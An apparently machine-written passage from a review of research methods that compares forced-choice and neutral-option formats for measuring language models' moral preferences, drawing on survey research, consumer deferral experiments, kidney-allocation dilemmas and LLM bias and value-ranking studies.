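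In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's choices depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, while the second's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. The question avoids the attractive word "equally", but it bundles the personal features together, so someone who wanted to protect children but was appalled by discrimination against the poor would have had to reject the second car.

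"Equally" is also ambiguous, as Paulo and Bigman later argued when they proposed "impartiality" as a better concept. A car that draws lots treats two people equally, and so does a car that always stays in its lane without detecting who they are, but the two cars would often kill different people. Researchers who give a model the option "treat both equally" would learn more by asking what it would then do.

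### What pollsters learned from "don't know"

The best argument from human data for forcing a choice comes from survey research. Many polling organisations leave out "don't know" on the advice of Jon Krosnick and colleagues, who studied face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990 and published their results in 2002. They found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest. People who could have worked out an opinion said they had none. This is a form of *satisficing*, which means giving an answer that is just good enough to avoid the work of finding a better one. People were especially likely to choose the option late in the interview or if they put little effort into answering.

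Embarrassment is another reason to be suspicious of "don't know". Adam Berinsky argued in 2004 that the option biases polls on subjects such as racial integration, because it lets people avoid stating a view that others would find unacceptable. In these cases, the respondents who decline do have opinions, but the published percentages leave them out.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice again with 4,810 Americans. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies and offered "don't know" to half of them. The other half were told they could skip any question, but they skipped only 10 of 19,240. Those offered "don't know" chose it or skipped 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. On the federal estate tax, which few people understand well, 38.5% said they didn't know.

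The difference between 10 and 2,868 matters to anyone who designs a questionnaire. Telling people in general terms that they could decline had almost no effect, while listing declining as an option had a large one. If a study finds that people rarely decline, readers need to know whether declining was one of the listed answers.

Elkjær and Wlezien expected that people without an opinion would guess when they had to answer, which pushes the result towards an even split. Suppose 60% of respondents have a view and divide 80 to 20 in favour of a policy, while the other 40% guess at random. Measured support is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%, instead of 80%.

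The actual effect was mostly much smaller. Among people who gave an opinion, offering "don't know" moved the balance by an average of one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Krosnick's advice therefore does little harm for finding out which side of a familiar issue is more popular. But people who knew little about politics were more affected. They split almost evenly over keeping the estate tax when they had to answer, but when "don't know" was available, only 39% of those who expressed a view wanted to keep it. Their answers on abortion moved by 7.2 points. On three of the eight issues, however, the less informed did not shift in the predicted direction, so random guessing can't be the whole explanation.

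Forcing a choice also made people less sure of their answers, especially on the estate tax. One respondent who had said "don't know" was then asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

### Shoppers who would rather not choose

Pollsters usually ask each question once, so they can't easily tell whether a forced opinion is stable. Economists can test this by offering the same goods in many combinations. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a well-known example of why people might decline to choose. He found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

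In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation with five headsets of similar price but different strengths. One, for example, had a less familiar brand but was the only wireless model. Students chose from 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset every time, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

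The researchers charged people for deferring, to discourage them from doing it out of laziness. In the second of two experiments, each student started with £8 and had a one-in-four chance of winning a headset from a randomly selected menu. A winner who had deferred on that menu lost 50 pence and then had to choose. A winner who had chosen and then switched to a different headset lost £6. Paying the small fee therefore made sense only for students who were unsure enough to want to avoid a mistake, or who disliked choosing enough to put it off.

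The students who could defer generally made more consistent choices. Choices are consistent if one fixed ranking could produce them all. Someone who picks headset X over Y from a menu of two, for instance, should not pick Y from a larger menu that also contains X. The gap between the groups appeared to narrow during the experiment, perhaps because students who had to choose worked out what they liked as they went along. For most students who sometimes deferred, an incomplete preference fitted their choices better than a complete ranking. They chose when one headset was better than all the others on the menu and deferred when they couldn't compare the best ones.

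This supports the view that forcing produces artifacts, but only for some of the choices. When students defer on hard menus, the remaining data come from easier menus, which should produce more consistent choices even if forcing doesn't impair anyone's judgment. The experiment doesn't show that students who clearly preferred X to Y were less likely to choose X when forced.

People also defer more when the options are close in attractiveness (Dhar, 1997). Deferrals don't come evenly from all options. Dhar and Itamar Simonson reported in 2003 that adding a no-choice option took a disproportionate share from middling products, such as a camera of medium price and quality. An unsure shopper can easily justify the middle option when forced to choose, but prefers to buy nothing if allowed. A dilemma with only two actions has no middle option, but one action may still be easier to justify than the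 other.

### Indecision about kidneys

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues (2021) studied people who had to allocate a kidney. Dickerson and colleagues later gave the same scenarios to language models. The scenarios use 14 pairs of patients. In nine pairs, the patients differ in a single attribute. In the other five, a patient who does better on one attribute may do worse on another.

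McElfresh and colleagues treated indecision as behaviour to be explained, and wrote down several rules that might produce it. Suppose a person gives each patient a score, u(A) and u(B). A rule based on difference has the person decline when the scores are too close:

|u(A) − u(B)| < λ

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is how large a gap the person needs before choosing. If λ is 1, scores of 7.0 and 6.5 lead to indecision, and scores of 7.0 and 4.0 lead to a choice. Another rule is based on desirability, so that the person declines when neither patient scores highly enough, even if one is clearly ahead. A third is based on conflict, where each patient has the better claim in some respect.

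Under the difference rule, declining shows that a person values the two patients about equally, which is what researchers assume when they score a refusal as a tie. Under the other two rules, a person might decline despite having a definite favourite. Dhar's finding supports the difference rule for consumer goods, but moral choices may work differently, and one person may follow several rules.

### What carries over to language models

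Krosnick's case for forcing a choice depends largely on people making less effort when they are tired or want to finish the interview, which does not apply to a language model. If a model answers "it depends" late in a long questionnaire, the answer needs another explanation. Earlier questions might still affect it if they remain in the conversation, but researchers can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each question.

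Berinsky's argument applies better to language models. A model feels no embarrassment, but developers train it partly on people's ratings of its replies. If raters dislike verdicts about who deserves to live and approve of polite refusals, the model can learn to decline even when it would lean towards one patient if forced to choose. Forcing a choice could then reveal a real preference, as Berinsky's argument suggests it might in a poll. It could also produce the answer raters found least objectionable, just as a person who can no longer say "don't know" about racial integration may give the socially acceptable answer.

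If a thousand people guess, their guesses roughly cancel out, but a thousand answers from one model may all contain the same guess. In the 14 kidney scenarios, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority's choice. Dickerson and colleagues ran each model through the scenarios 60 times, and the share was between 0.24% and 6.19% for the eight models they compared on this measure. The human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, so it doesn't directly measure indecision. The low figures for models don't show firm preferences either, because a model with no preference could still pick the same patient every time.

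Researchers also cannot measure how strongly a model avoids a choice by charging it 50 pence to decline. But they can repeat the wording test from the Moral Machine dispute. Half of the prompts would offer the option to "treat both patients equally", and the other half would word that option as "let one patient die without considering who they are". If the model picks the first version much more often than the second, its neutral answers depend partly on how pleasant the option sounds.

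## Experiments that add a neutral answer

Bigman and Gray offered a neutral answer to one group of people but not to another. With a language model, researchers can compare the two formats more directly by asking the same model the same questions with and without a neutral answer. Three research groups have done this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. The first found that a ranking of human lives disappeared once the model could say it had no preference. The second found that neutral answers can make a model's priorities look either much more consistent or not consistent at all. The third concluded that a neutral answer changes very little.

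### Lives in eleven countries

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported, based on forced choices, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and colleagues tested whether this result depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using either a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle or a four-point scale without that midpoint.

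Khan and colleagues used all 55 pairs of 11 countries, presented each pair in both orders and asked every question three times, which gave 330 ratings on each scale. A country's score was its average rating, converted so that 0.5 means no preference. On the four-point scale, the scores formed a hierarchy of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so every country scored exactly 0.5. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format.

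An order effect alone can't explain the four-point hierarchy, because each country appeared equally often as the first and second option, so a habit of favouring the first would cancel out. Chance could account for some of the spread, since each score is based on only 60 ratings. If the hierarchy is more than chance, something about the countries influences the answer when the model has to choose. That could be a weak preference or just an association learned from text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences between countries shift with deployment context, which suggests that they don't follow a fixed order of priority.

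The midpoint is also hard to interpret. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research on human surveys in which people used a middle category to express a moderate view or indecision, and sometimes to avoid disclosing their attitude. A midpoint answer from GPT-4o might mean that it values the lives equally, that it has learned that equality is the acceptable answer, or that its preference is too slight to count as "somewhat prefer", the weakest decisive answer on the scale.

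Varying the number of lives would have helped here. A model that values all lives equally should have no preference between saving one person and saving another, but it should prefer saving two people to saving one, wherever they live. If it still answered "No preference" when choosing between two people and one, it would be avoiding the comparison.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers and fitted curves to the choices to estimate how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead, as they acknowledge, so their four-point result reproduces the general pattern but not the exchange rates. They ran this comparison only on GPT-4o.

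In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), every model chose "Balanced" every time when the other options were to favour oneself or others. The researchers then removed that option, so their measure of altruistic behaviour comes entirely from forced choices.

### Sixteen values, stated and in context

Like Chiu and colleagues, Mahajan and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's stated ranking of 16 values and the contextual ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They tested 24 models and drew the stated ranking from abstract questions, such as which of two values should take priority when they conflict.

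The models used "Equal" and "Depends" heavily when they could. On the abstract questions, neutrality rates ran from 48.2% to 100%. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still picked an action, Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal" about 70% of the time, and the Mistral 3 8B models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma. The effect on the correlation depended on where the neutral answers were available:

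| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

In the mixed format, more capable models also tended to have better-matched rankings. The correlation between capability and match was 0.58 across the 16 models with a published capability score, compared with −0.2 when both sides were forced. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few models, and a second measure of the same relationship was weaker and could easily be due to chance.

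### Weak preferences or easy comparisons

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to filtering. When a model has to rank two values it hardly distinguishes, its choice is mostly noise, which obscures how it ranks the values it does distinguish. Allowing "Equal" and "Depends" removes those noisy choices and leaves the strong preferences, which match the model's behaviour.

Something like this must be happening, because deleting answers at random would make a ranking noisier and would not normally improve the match. But the match would also improve if the models had answered only the easy comparisons. Suppose a model chooses truthfulness over creativity but answers "Depends" when asked to choose between truthfulness and privacy. Its stated ranking will separate the values near the top from those near the bottom, but only a few answers will determine the order within each group.

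A ranking this coarse can still produce a high correlation. Suppose the abstract questions reveal only which eight values belong in the top half of the contextual ranking, and the order within each half is random. The ranks from 1 to 16 have a variance of 21.25, and the difference between the halves accounts for 16 of it, so the expected correlation is 16/21.25, or about 0.75. A correlation of about 0.7 therefore doesn't show that the stated ranking correctly predicts choices between closely ranked values, which are largely what researchers write dilemmas to study.

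The forced answers to the abstract questions could help separate these explanations. For each pair of values on which a model later gave a neutral answer, a researcher could check which value it picked when it had no neutral option. If those picks change with the wording or order, the preference was weak, as Mahajan and colleagues suppose. If the picks are stable and match the model's choices in the dilemmas, the neutral answers hid a real preference. If they are stable but contradict those choices, dropping the neutral answers removed real disagreements and made the model look more consistent than it is.

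Another result is mild evidence against the filtered ranking being a robust hierarchy. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions, told it always to favour the higher value, and ran the dilemmas again. The models' choices did not reliably match their rankings any better, and the Claude models' choices matched worse. If the ranking already described how the Claude models decide, telling them to follow it should not have reduced the match much. But the long instruction might have interfered with their decisions.

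Wording could also have contributed to the rise. The original abstract questions included "Which is more important to uphold", while the new ones ask which value should take priority when the two conflict. If the forced baseline kept the original wording, the new questions may have matched the dilemmas better partly because they describe a conflict.

The collapse in the third format is harder to explain by filtering alone. If removing weak answers from the abstract questions improves the match, removing them from the dilemmas too might improve it further. Mahajan and colleagues point out that many models gave too few decisive answers to support a ranking. Researchers could test whether this scarcity explains the collapse by deleting the same number of forced dilemma answers at random. If the correlation also collapses, scarcity is a sufficient explanation. If it does not, the dilemmas that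 a model still answers must differ from the rest, for example because one side is much more serious. The negative correlations need no explanation unless they are large, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 values typically differs from zero by about 0.26 in either direction.

The mixed format also offers some support for forced choices. The models still had to pick an action in all 3,000 dilemmas, and no stated ranking could have matched those picks at 0.7 if they had been random.

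### Declining to compare men and women

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is a study of social bias, so most of its questions are not value dilemmas. One question, for example, is which sentence is odder, one about a schoolboy who plays football or one about a schoolboy who plays with dolls. The questions closest to value dilemmas come from DiscrimEvalGen, a test about who should receive a benefit. In one case, a man and a woman with identical medical details need the same kidney.

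Their main results cover ten open models, with 25 replies to each prompt and the options in both orders. The score is a *parity gap*, the share of decisive answers for one option minus the share for the other. A model that picks the woman 60 times and the man 40 times has a gap of 20 points. The researchers then added a third answer, "Prefer not to answer", and recalculated the gaps from the decisive answers that remained. These are the results for gender:

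| Test | What the model must decide | Share of neutral answers | Gaps that moved by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Which sentence is odder | 0.4% to 19.6% | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | Which sentence is odder | 0.5% to 43.6% | 4 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who wrote an abusive message | 0% to 84.0% | 3 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should receive a benefit | 38.4% to 98.0% | 6 of 10 |
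| BBQ | Who did something, when the text gives no evidence | 80.5% to 99.7% | 9 of 10 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues write that the neutral option rarely moves a gap by more than 5 points and that the remaining decisive answers closely resemble the forced ones. Their results only partly support this, since 23 of the 50 gaps moved by at least 5 points. The claim holds best for StereoSet, where the models seldom declined, so the two sets of answers were bound to be similar. It fails on most of BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, where the models declined most often.

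The evidence is better for the broader argument that a high rate of neutral answers can hide a preference. When gpt-oss-120b could decline to say who wrote an abusive message, it declined 48% of the time, but when it answered, it almost always named the man. Its gap was 99.8 points, up from 84.8 when it had to choose. On BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, how often a model declined also barely predicted the size of its gap, so ranking the models' fairness by their rate of neutral answers would have been misleading.

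It is less clear whether the neutral answer hides a settled preference. On DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 77 points when it reasoned before choosing, but by only 24 points when it answered immediately. The gap was 0.6 points when the researchers asked about the man and the woman in separate yes-or-no questions, though this is a weaker test because a model can approve both people. Still, a preference that depends this much on the format looks more like a way of breaking ties than a firm priority for women.

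A model can correctly report that a user is neutral and still favour one option when it has to choose. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which models played a user who, according to the prompt, had no colour preference. The models restated this correctly, but when they had to choose between, say, a bright and a muted phone case, their choices often changed if the researchers switched the user from cautious to fond of risk. This happened in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite colour preference, the figure fell to 3.6% at most.

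The lean in this experiment was systematic, which fits the argument that neutral answers can hide a lean. But it can't have been the user's preference, because the prompt had ruled that out. A forced ranking of countries or values could likewise be repeatable without being an order of priority.

### Models that claim to choose at random

When forced to choose, a model sometimes says it is choosing at random, as in the man-or-woman car dilemma that Samway and colleagues printed. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested such claims by swapping the two options. A model that chooses at random should pick the same person in both orders about half the time, while a model that always picks the first option should pick a different person each time.

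On StereoSet, the ten models picked the same target in 58.6% to 81.8% of cases, and on DiscrimEvalGen in 35.0% to 89.8%. Most figures across the five tests were above 50%, which suggests that the models often had a preference even when they claimed to choose at random. However, the method is rough because it counted any reply that contained a term such as "coin flip", "not sure", "ambiguous" or "either", and many of those replies may not have claimed randomness.

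The researchers therefore ran a cleaner version in which they told the models to answer randomly. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B, a Llama model trained to reason, had a gap of 62.8 points on StereoSet with or without this instruction. But gpt-oss-120b's gap fell from 65.2 points to 2.8, and Qwen3.5 27B's fell from 58.0 to almost zero. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that most models did not answer randomly. On StereoSet, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 27B look like exceptions, although they kept larger gaps on some other tests. Even a gap near zero doesn't prove that a model answered randomly, because a model that always named the first option would also have one.

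A researcher ranking values shouldn't assume that picks described as random will cancel out. A model might choose privacy over care nearly every time, even when its output describes each choice as a coin toss.

### The ratio test

Comparing a model's choices with and without a neutral answer can show whether forcing a choice only fills in the missing answers. In the earlier example, a model faces 100 dilemmas, picks value A 30 times and value B 10 times, and declines the other 60. Suppose it declined by answering "Equal" or "Depends". Its ratio of A to B is 3. When it must choose, it picks A 60 times and B 40 times, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

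When the model had to choose, its answers split 60 to 40. They would have split 75 to 25 if the 60 neutral cases had divided in the same proportion as the 40 decisive answers. If the decisive answers stayed the same, the neutral cases must have split 30 to 30. Guessing would produce this even split, and so would an order effect if each value came first equally often.

If the forced result had instead been 75 to 25, the neutral cases would have split 45 to 15, the same 3 to 1 ratio as the answered ones. We would expect this if the neutral answers concealed the same preference.

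The way researchers score neutral answers determines which of these patterns they notice. Khan and colleagues' midpoint counts as half a point for each side, whereas Marcuzzi and colleagues mostly leave neutral answers out:

| What the 60 neutral answers conceal | Forced answers | Share for A, neutral answers as half points | Share for A, neutral answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so forced picks are guesses | 60 to 40 | 60% before, 60% after | 60% before, 75% after |
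| The same preference as the decisive answers | 75 to 25 | 75% before, 60% after | 75% before, 75% after |

In both rows, the model gives 30 answers for A, 10 for B and 60 neutral ones when neutral answers are available. If each neutral answer counts as half a point for each option, adding the neutral option appears to matter only when it conceals a preference, whereas if neutral answers are dropped, it appears to matter only when there is no preference to conceal. One study can therefore report a large effect and another almost none, even if their models behave alike.

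The experiments also offered different neutral answers. "No preference" is a judgment about the options, while "Prefer not to answer" reveals no judgment. In Mahajan and colleagues' abstract questions, a single option covered both "it depends" and "I cannot decide". The questions differed too, and a model may well have an opinion about which sentence is odder but none about whose life to save. On the questions closest to value dilemmas, the results conflict less than the conclusions do, since many models usually took the neutral answer when it was available.

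An even split among the neutral cases in the ratio test may not mean that the model is guessing, because it might firmly prefer A in half of them and B in the other half. Repeating those dilemmas with new wording and the options swapped would show whether its picks are stable. The test also assumes that a model's decisive answers stay the same in both formats, which researchers should check for each dilemma.

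Matching the dilemmas also makes the test more sensitive. With only 100 dilemmas, a rise in A's share from 60% to 75% could be chance. The researcher can instead compare the forced picks in the two groups. A wins 75% of the 40 dilemmas the model was willing to decide and 50% of the other 60, and chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a hundred times.

### Which experiments permit the test

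The ratio test does not work for Khan and colleagues' experiment because GPT-4o gave no decisive answers on the five-point scale, so there is no second ratio to compare with the first. A finer scale or pairs with unequal numbers of lives might produce some decisive answers.

Marcuzzi and colleagues come closest to running it, because their parity gaps convert into approximate ratios. A gap of 20 points, for example, means 60% against 40%, or a ratio of 1.5. Four of their results show how much the outcome varies:

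| Model and test | Neutral answers | Ratio when forced | Ratio when the model may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B, DiscrimEvalGen | 88.0% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, RedditBias | 43.6% | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, RedditBias | 36.0% | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DiscrimEvalGen | 91.9% | 7.8 | 2.0 |

The first two rows fit the view that the remaining answers resemble the forced ones. In the third, the ratio nearly doubles, so forcing a choice seems to have diluted a stronger preference. The fourth appears to show the opposite, possibly because the researchers entered an even split for any prompt whose 25 replies were all neutral, which pulls the average gap towards zero.

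This rule can hide a very large skew. On BBQ, DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B gave neutral answers 99.5% of the time, and its recorded gap fell from 24.2 points to 8.2. Since only one reply in 200 was decisive and each prompt got 25 replies, at most about one prompt in eight can have received a decisive answer. The other prompts counted as zero in the average. For the average still to be 8.2, the gap on the prompts with a decisive answer must have been at least about 60 points. The model's decisive answers were therefore much more skewed than its forced answers as a whole.

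Even this doesn't prove that forcing the model to choose changed its answers. The few prompts it answered may have been the ones with the strongest stereotypes, and its forced choices on those prompts may have been just as lopsided. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the model's answers in the two formats prompt by prompt.

Mahajan and colleagues have the most suitable data for value dilemmas. They gave each model the same 3,000 dilemmas with and without a neutral answer and published the models' answers and their code, but they compared only the resulting rankings. Anyone could use the published data to compare a model's decisive answers when neutral was allowed with its forced picks on the same dilemmas. We would learn little about the Mistral models this way, because they gave almost no decisive answers. The Llama models would be better candidates, and Gemma 3 4B may have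 given several hundred decisive answers.

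## Experiments that offer a third course of action

A lottery or a compromise settles a dilemma, whereas a neutral answer does not. Each also serves values of its own. A lottery gives both sides an equal chance, while a compromise secures part of what each side is meant to protect.

### Flipping a coin for a kidney

After their forced-choice experiment, Dickerson and colleagues gave the models the same 14 pairs of patients with "Flip a coin" as a third answer. People had chosen the coin flip at similar rates across most of the pairs, but the models hardly chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though much less often than people.

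The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B never flipped the coin at either a low or a high temperature. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped it almost every time at the high temperature. Those flips are poor evidence of hesitation, because the two models also often wrote gibberish at that setting, and the researchers asked again until they got a clear decision.

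The models also rarely chose the wordings that replaced the coin flip, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "Neither patient deserves the kidney", although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The low rate therefore can't be explained by models hesitating but avoiding the coin because gambling with a life seems wrong.

Training can easily make models flip the coin more often. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller open models on kidney decisions from 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs with the coin available. The models learned from 30 decisions per person, or 3,960 in total, and the researchers tested them on the rest. None of the four flipped the coin before this training, but afterwards they often did. Qwen 3 14B, the most accurate, correctly predicted 45% of the human answers before training and 66% after.

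The trained models still flipped the coin at the wrong times. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. Some of this failure was probably unavoidable, because the models were given a description of the patients but not of the person deciding. A small conventional neural network trained on the same pooled decisions reached about 67%. In a separate test, the researchers fitted such a network to each person, using only 20 of that person's decisions, and it reached 76%, so hesitation may depend as much on the person deciding as on the patients.

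### Lotteries when one patient is to blame

Three of the same four researchers later found the opposite pattern. Hosseini and colleagues described two patients who differed only in that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure. Patient B had since stopped, and the doctor expected both patients to do equally well after a transplant. The models could choose Patient A, choose Patient B or "decide randomly". The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem before answering), which made 19 configurations.

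The models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. In an earlier study that used the same scenarios, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B and about 29% chose to decide at random. Two models were clear exceptions. Llama 4 Scout picked Patient A almost every time, but Patient A was always both the blameless patient and the first option, so always picking the first option would give the same result. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human answers overall, but it picked Patient B in about 20% of trials.

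Hosseini and colleagues also asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average agreement was 5.6, while people averaged 3.9, close to neutral. The models generally agreed that Patient B was responsible for the behaviour (5.4, compared with 6.0 for people), but agreed much less that it was Patient B's own fault if the kidney went to Patient A (2.9, compared with 4.8).

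Blame affected the allocation somewhat. The models gave the kidney to Patient A in 24.2% of trials when both patients had known about the health risk, and in 7.5% when neither had known or had easy access to the information. A fixed habit of answering "randomly" would not produce this difference.

The researchers then tested whether the label on the third option mattered, using five of the models in nine configurations:

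| Label of the third option | Share of trials in which models chose it |
|---|---|
| "Decide randomly" | 79.3% |
| "Leave it to chance" | 77.8% |
| "Flip a coin" | 73.5% |
| "Decline to choose" | 59.1% |

Hosseini and colleagues call the overall effect of wording small, but their overall result includes Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which account for four of the nine configurations and chose the third option every time, whatever its label. Assuming each configuration gave the same number of answers, the other five chose "decide randomly" about 63% of the time and "decline to choose" about 26% of the time. The models in those five configurations treat a lottery differently from a refusal. The two models that never varied may object to using blame in any form, or may just prefer whichever option avoids naming a patient.

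Extended reasoning made lotteries slightly more common. In the seven models tested both with and without it, the share of random decisions was 88.0% with reasoning and 81.5% without. Most of the change came from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's choices of Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five picked Patient A in at most 5% of trials either way, so reasoning had little room to reduce that figure. In a related set of scenarios, reasoning also made models hold Patient B more responsible for the illness and for missing the transplant. Reasoning therefore increased the blame models assigned, but not how often they acted on it.

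### Why the two kidney studies disagree

The studies differ in so many respects that the contrast between "rarely" and 82.6% has several possible explanations.

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age and dependents | Differ in 11 of 14 pairs | Identical |
| Harmful behaviour | Up to two drinks a day before diagnosis | Heavy drinking, drug abuse or smoking, by Patient B only |
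| After diagnosis | No information | Patient B stopped |
| Each patient's outlook | No information | Same for both |
| Knowledge of the risk | No information | Given, and varied |
| Third option | "Flip a coin", second in the list | "Decide randomly", last in the list |
| Other questions | None | Fairness, responsibility and fault |
| Models | From 2024 and 2025 | Mostly from 2025 and 2026 |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the patients differ. Age, dependents and health are common grounds for preferring one patient, so models use them. Models do not use past behaviour that has no effect on a patient's prospects, so when it is the only difference, they have no basis for choosing.

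Drinking is the best test of this explanation because both studies include it. In one of the original pairs, both patients were 32 and had no dependents, but one had two drinks a day and the other had none. When forced to choose, all nine models picked the non-drinker in every run at the default temperature. Blame for drinking may explain this choice, but so may a prediction that the non-drinker's transplant would last longer. The later study rules out the second reason by giving both patients the same outlook.

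Hosseini and colleagues' data on hip replacements offer some support. In those scenarios, smoking raised the risk of infection and poor healing after surgery but did not cause the illness. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of trials, although it had always decided randomly about kidneys. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 33% to 73%. But most other configurations continued to decide randomly, and the difference across all the models could easily have been due to chance. The effect of a medical reason on the choice seems to vary greatly between models.

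The way questions were grouped into conversations also contributed to the difference between the studies. In the later study, a model had usually answered similar scenarios earlier in the same conversation and saw the question about unfairness alongside the allocation question. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, random decisions fell from 83% to 64%. In the earlier study, separate conversations made random decisions more common. Gemini 1.5 Pro then always flipped the coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one. Removing the history therefore brought the two sets of results closer together, perhaps because models tend to repeat the kind of answer they have already given.

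Newer training might explain some of the remaining difference between the studies, but only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both. In the first, whether it flipped the coin depended on whether it could see its earlier answers. In the second, the label affected its use of the third option more than it did for any other model in the wording check. This suggests that the set-up matters for Llama, but we can't tell from one model how much of the difference is due to newer models.

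A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give old and new models the pair of 32-year-olds and add one fact at a time, first that the drinker has stopped, then that both patients have the same outlook. If coin flips become common in both old and new models once the outlook is equal, the medical explanation is right. If they become common only in the new models, training is the more likely cause. The medical explanation has the most evidence, but nobody has tested it directly.

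### Compromises and reframed dilemmas

A lottery still gives one patient everything and the other nothing, but many dilemmas allow a compromise, and people often choose one. In an experiment by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), as summarised in later work on language models, 1,745 people judged a dilemma about war in which intermediate options partly satisfied both of the conflicting values. Of these people, 71% chose a compromise in at least one condition. That figure includes people who compromised only once, but a format with only the two extremes would have recorded everyone in it as putting one value first.

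Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave people and 15 models more than two options in 307 dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest were situations an AI system might face, adapted from the dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues. Each had two opposing actions, a compromise that kept an aim from each side, and a *reframed alternative* that changed the conflict by introducing a new principle, another affected person or a different time frame. For the woman who learns that her brother is cheating on his wife, a compromise might be to give him a week to confess before she tells his wife. A reframed alternative might consider the couple's children and propose family counselling.

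Graduate students and graduates wrote the alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote those for the other 143, and the researchers screened what it wrote. The table shows how often people and models chose the alternatives. Closed models are those whose developers don't release the underlying files.

| Who chose | Compromise, human-written | Reframed, human-written | Either, human-written | Compromise, by GPT-5 | Reframed, by GPT-5 | Either, by GPT-5 |
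|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 37.8% | 24.5% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 69.9% | 20.3% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 29.3% | 16.1% | 45.4% | 55.0% | 31.1% | 86.1% |
| Open models | 20.4% | 14.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 25.9% | 15.0% | 41.0% | 52.1% | 29.9% | 82.0% |

Over all 307 dilemmas, the models chose one of the alternatives about 60% of the time and people about 61%. These rates are close because the models' figure averages two very different ones, 41% for human-written alternatives and 82% for those GPT-5 wrote. A person choosing at random among the four options would pick one of the two alternatives half the time, so the models chose human-written alternatives less often than chance. They chose human-written compromises 25.9% of the time, almost exactly the 25% expected by chance. Choi and colleagues'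 finding that models often prefer a compromise to either original action therefore depends heavily on the alternatives that GPT-5 wrote.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might reflect the dilemmas instead of who wrote the alternatives, because the two sets of alternatives belong to different dilemmas. But people judged the same two sets, and their rate rose by only about two percentage points. If the dilemmas in GPT-5's set had suited compromise better, people's rate should have risen more. GPT-5 favouring its own writing can't fully explain the gap either, because the gap was almost as large for the other models.

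Language models might prefer a style they share, or GPT-5's alternatives might be better. In a separate comparison of compromises from four sources, GPT-5's won 58% of their contests overall and the human-written ones won 29%. For that comparison, GPT-5 wrote alternatives for the same 164 dilemmas as the human authors. Researchers could put these into the four-option test and see whether the models' choices change when only the author changes.

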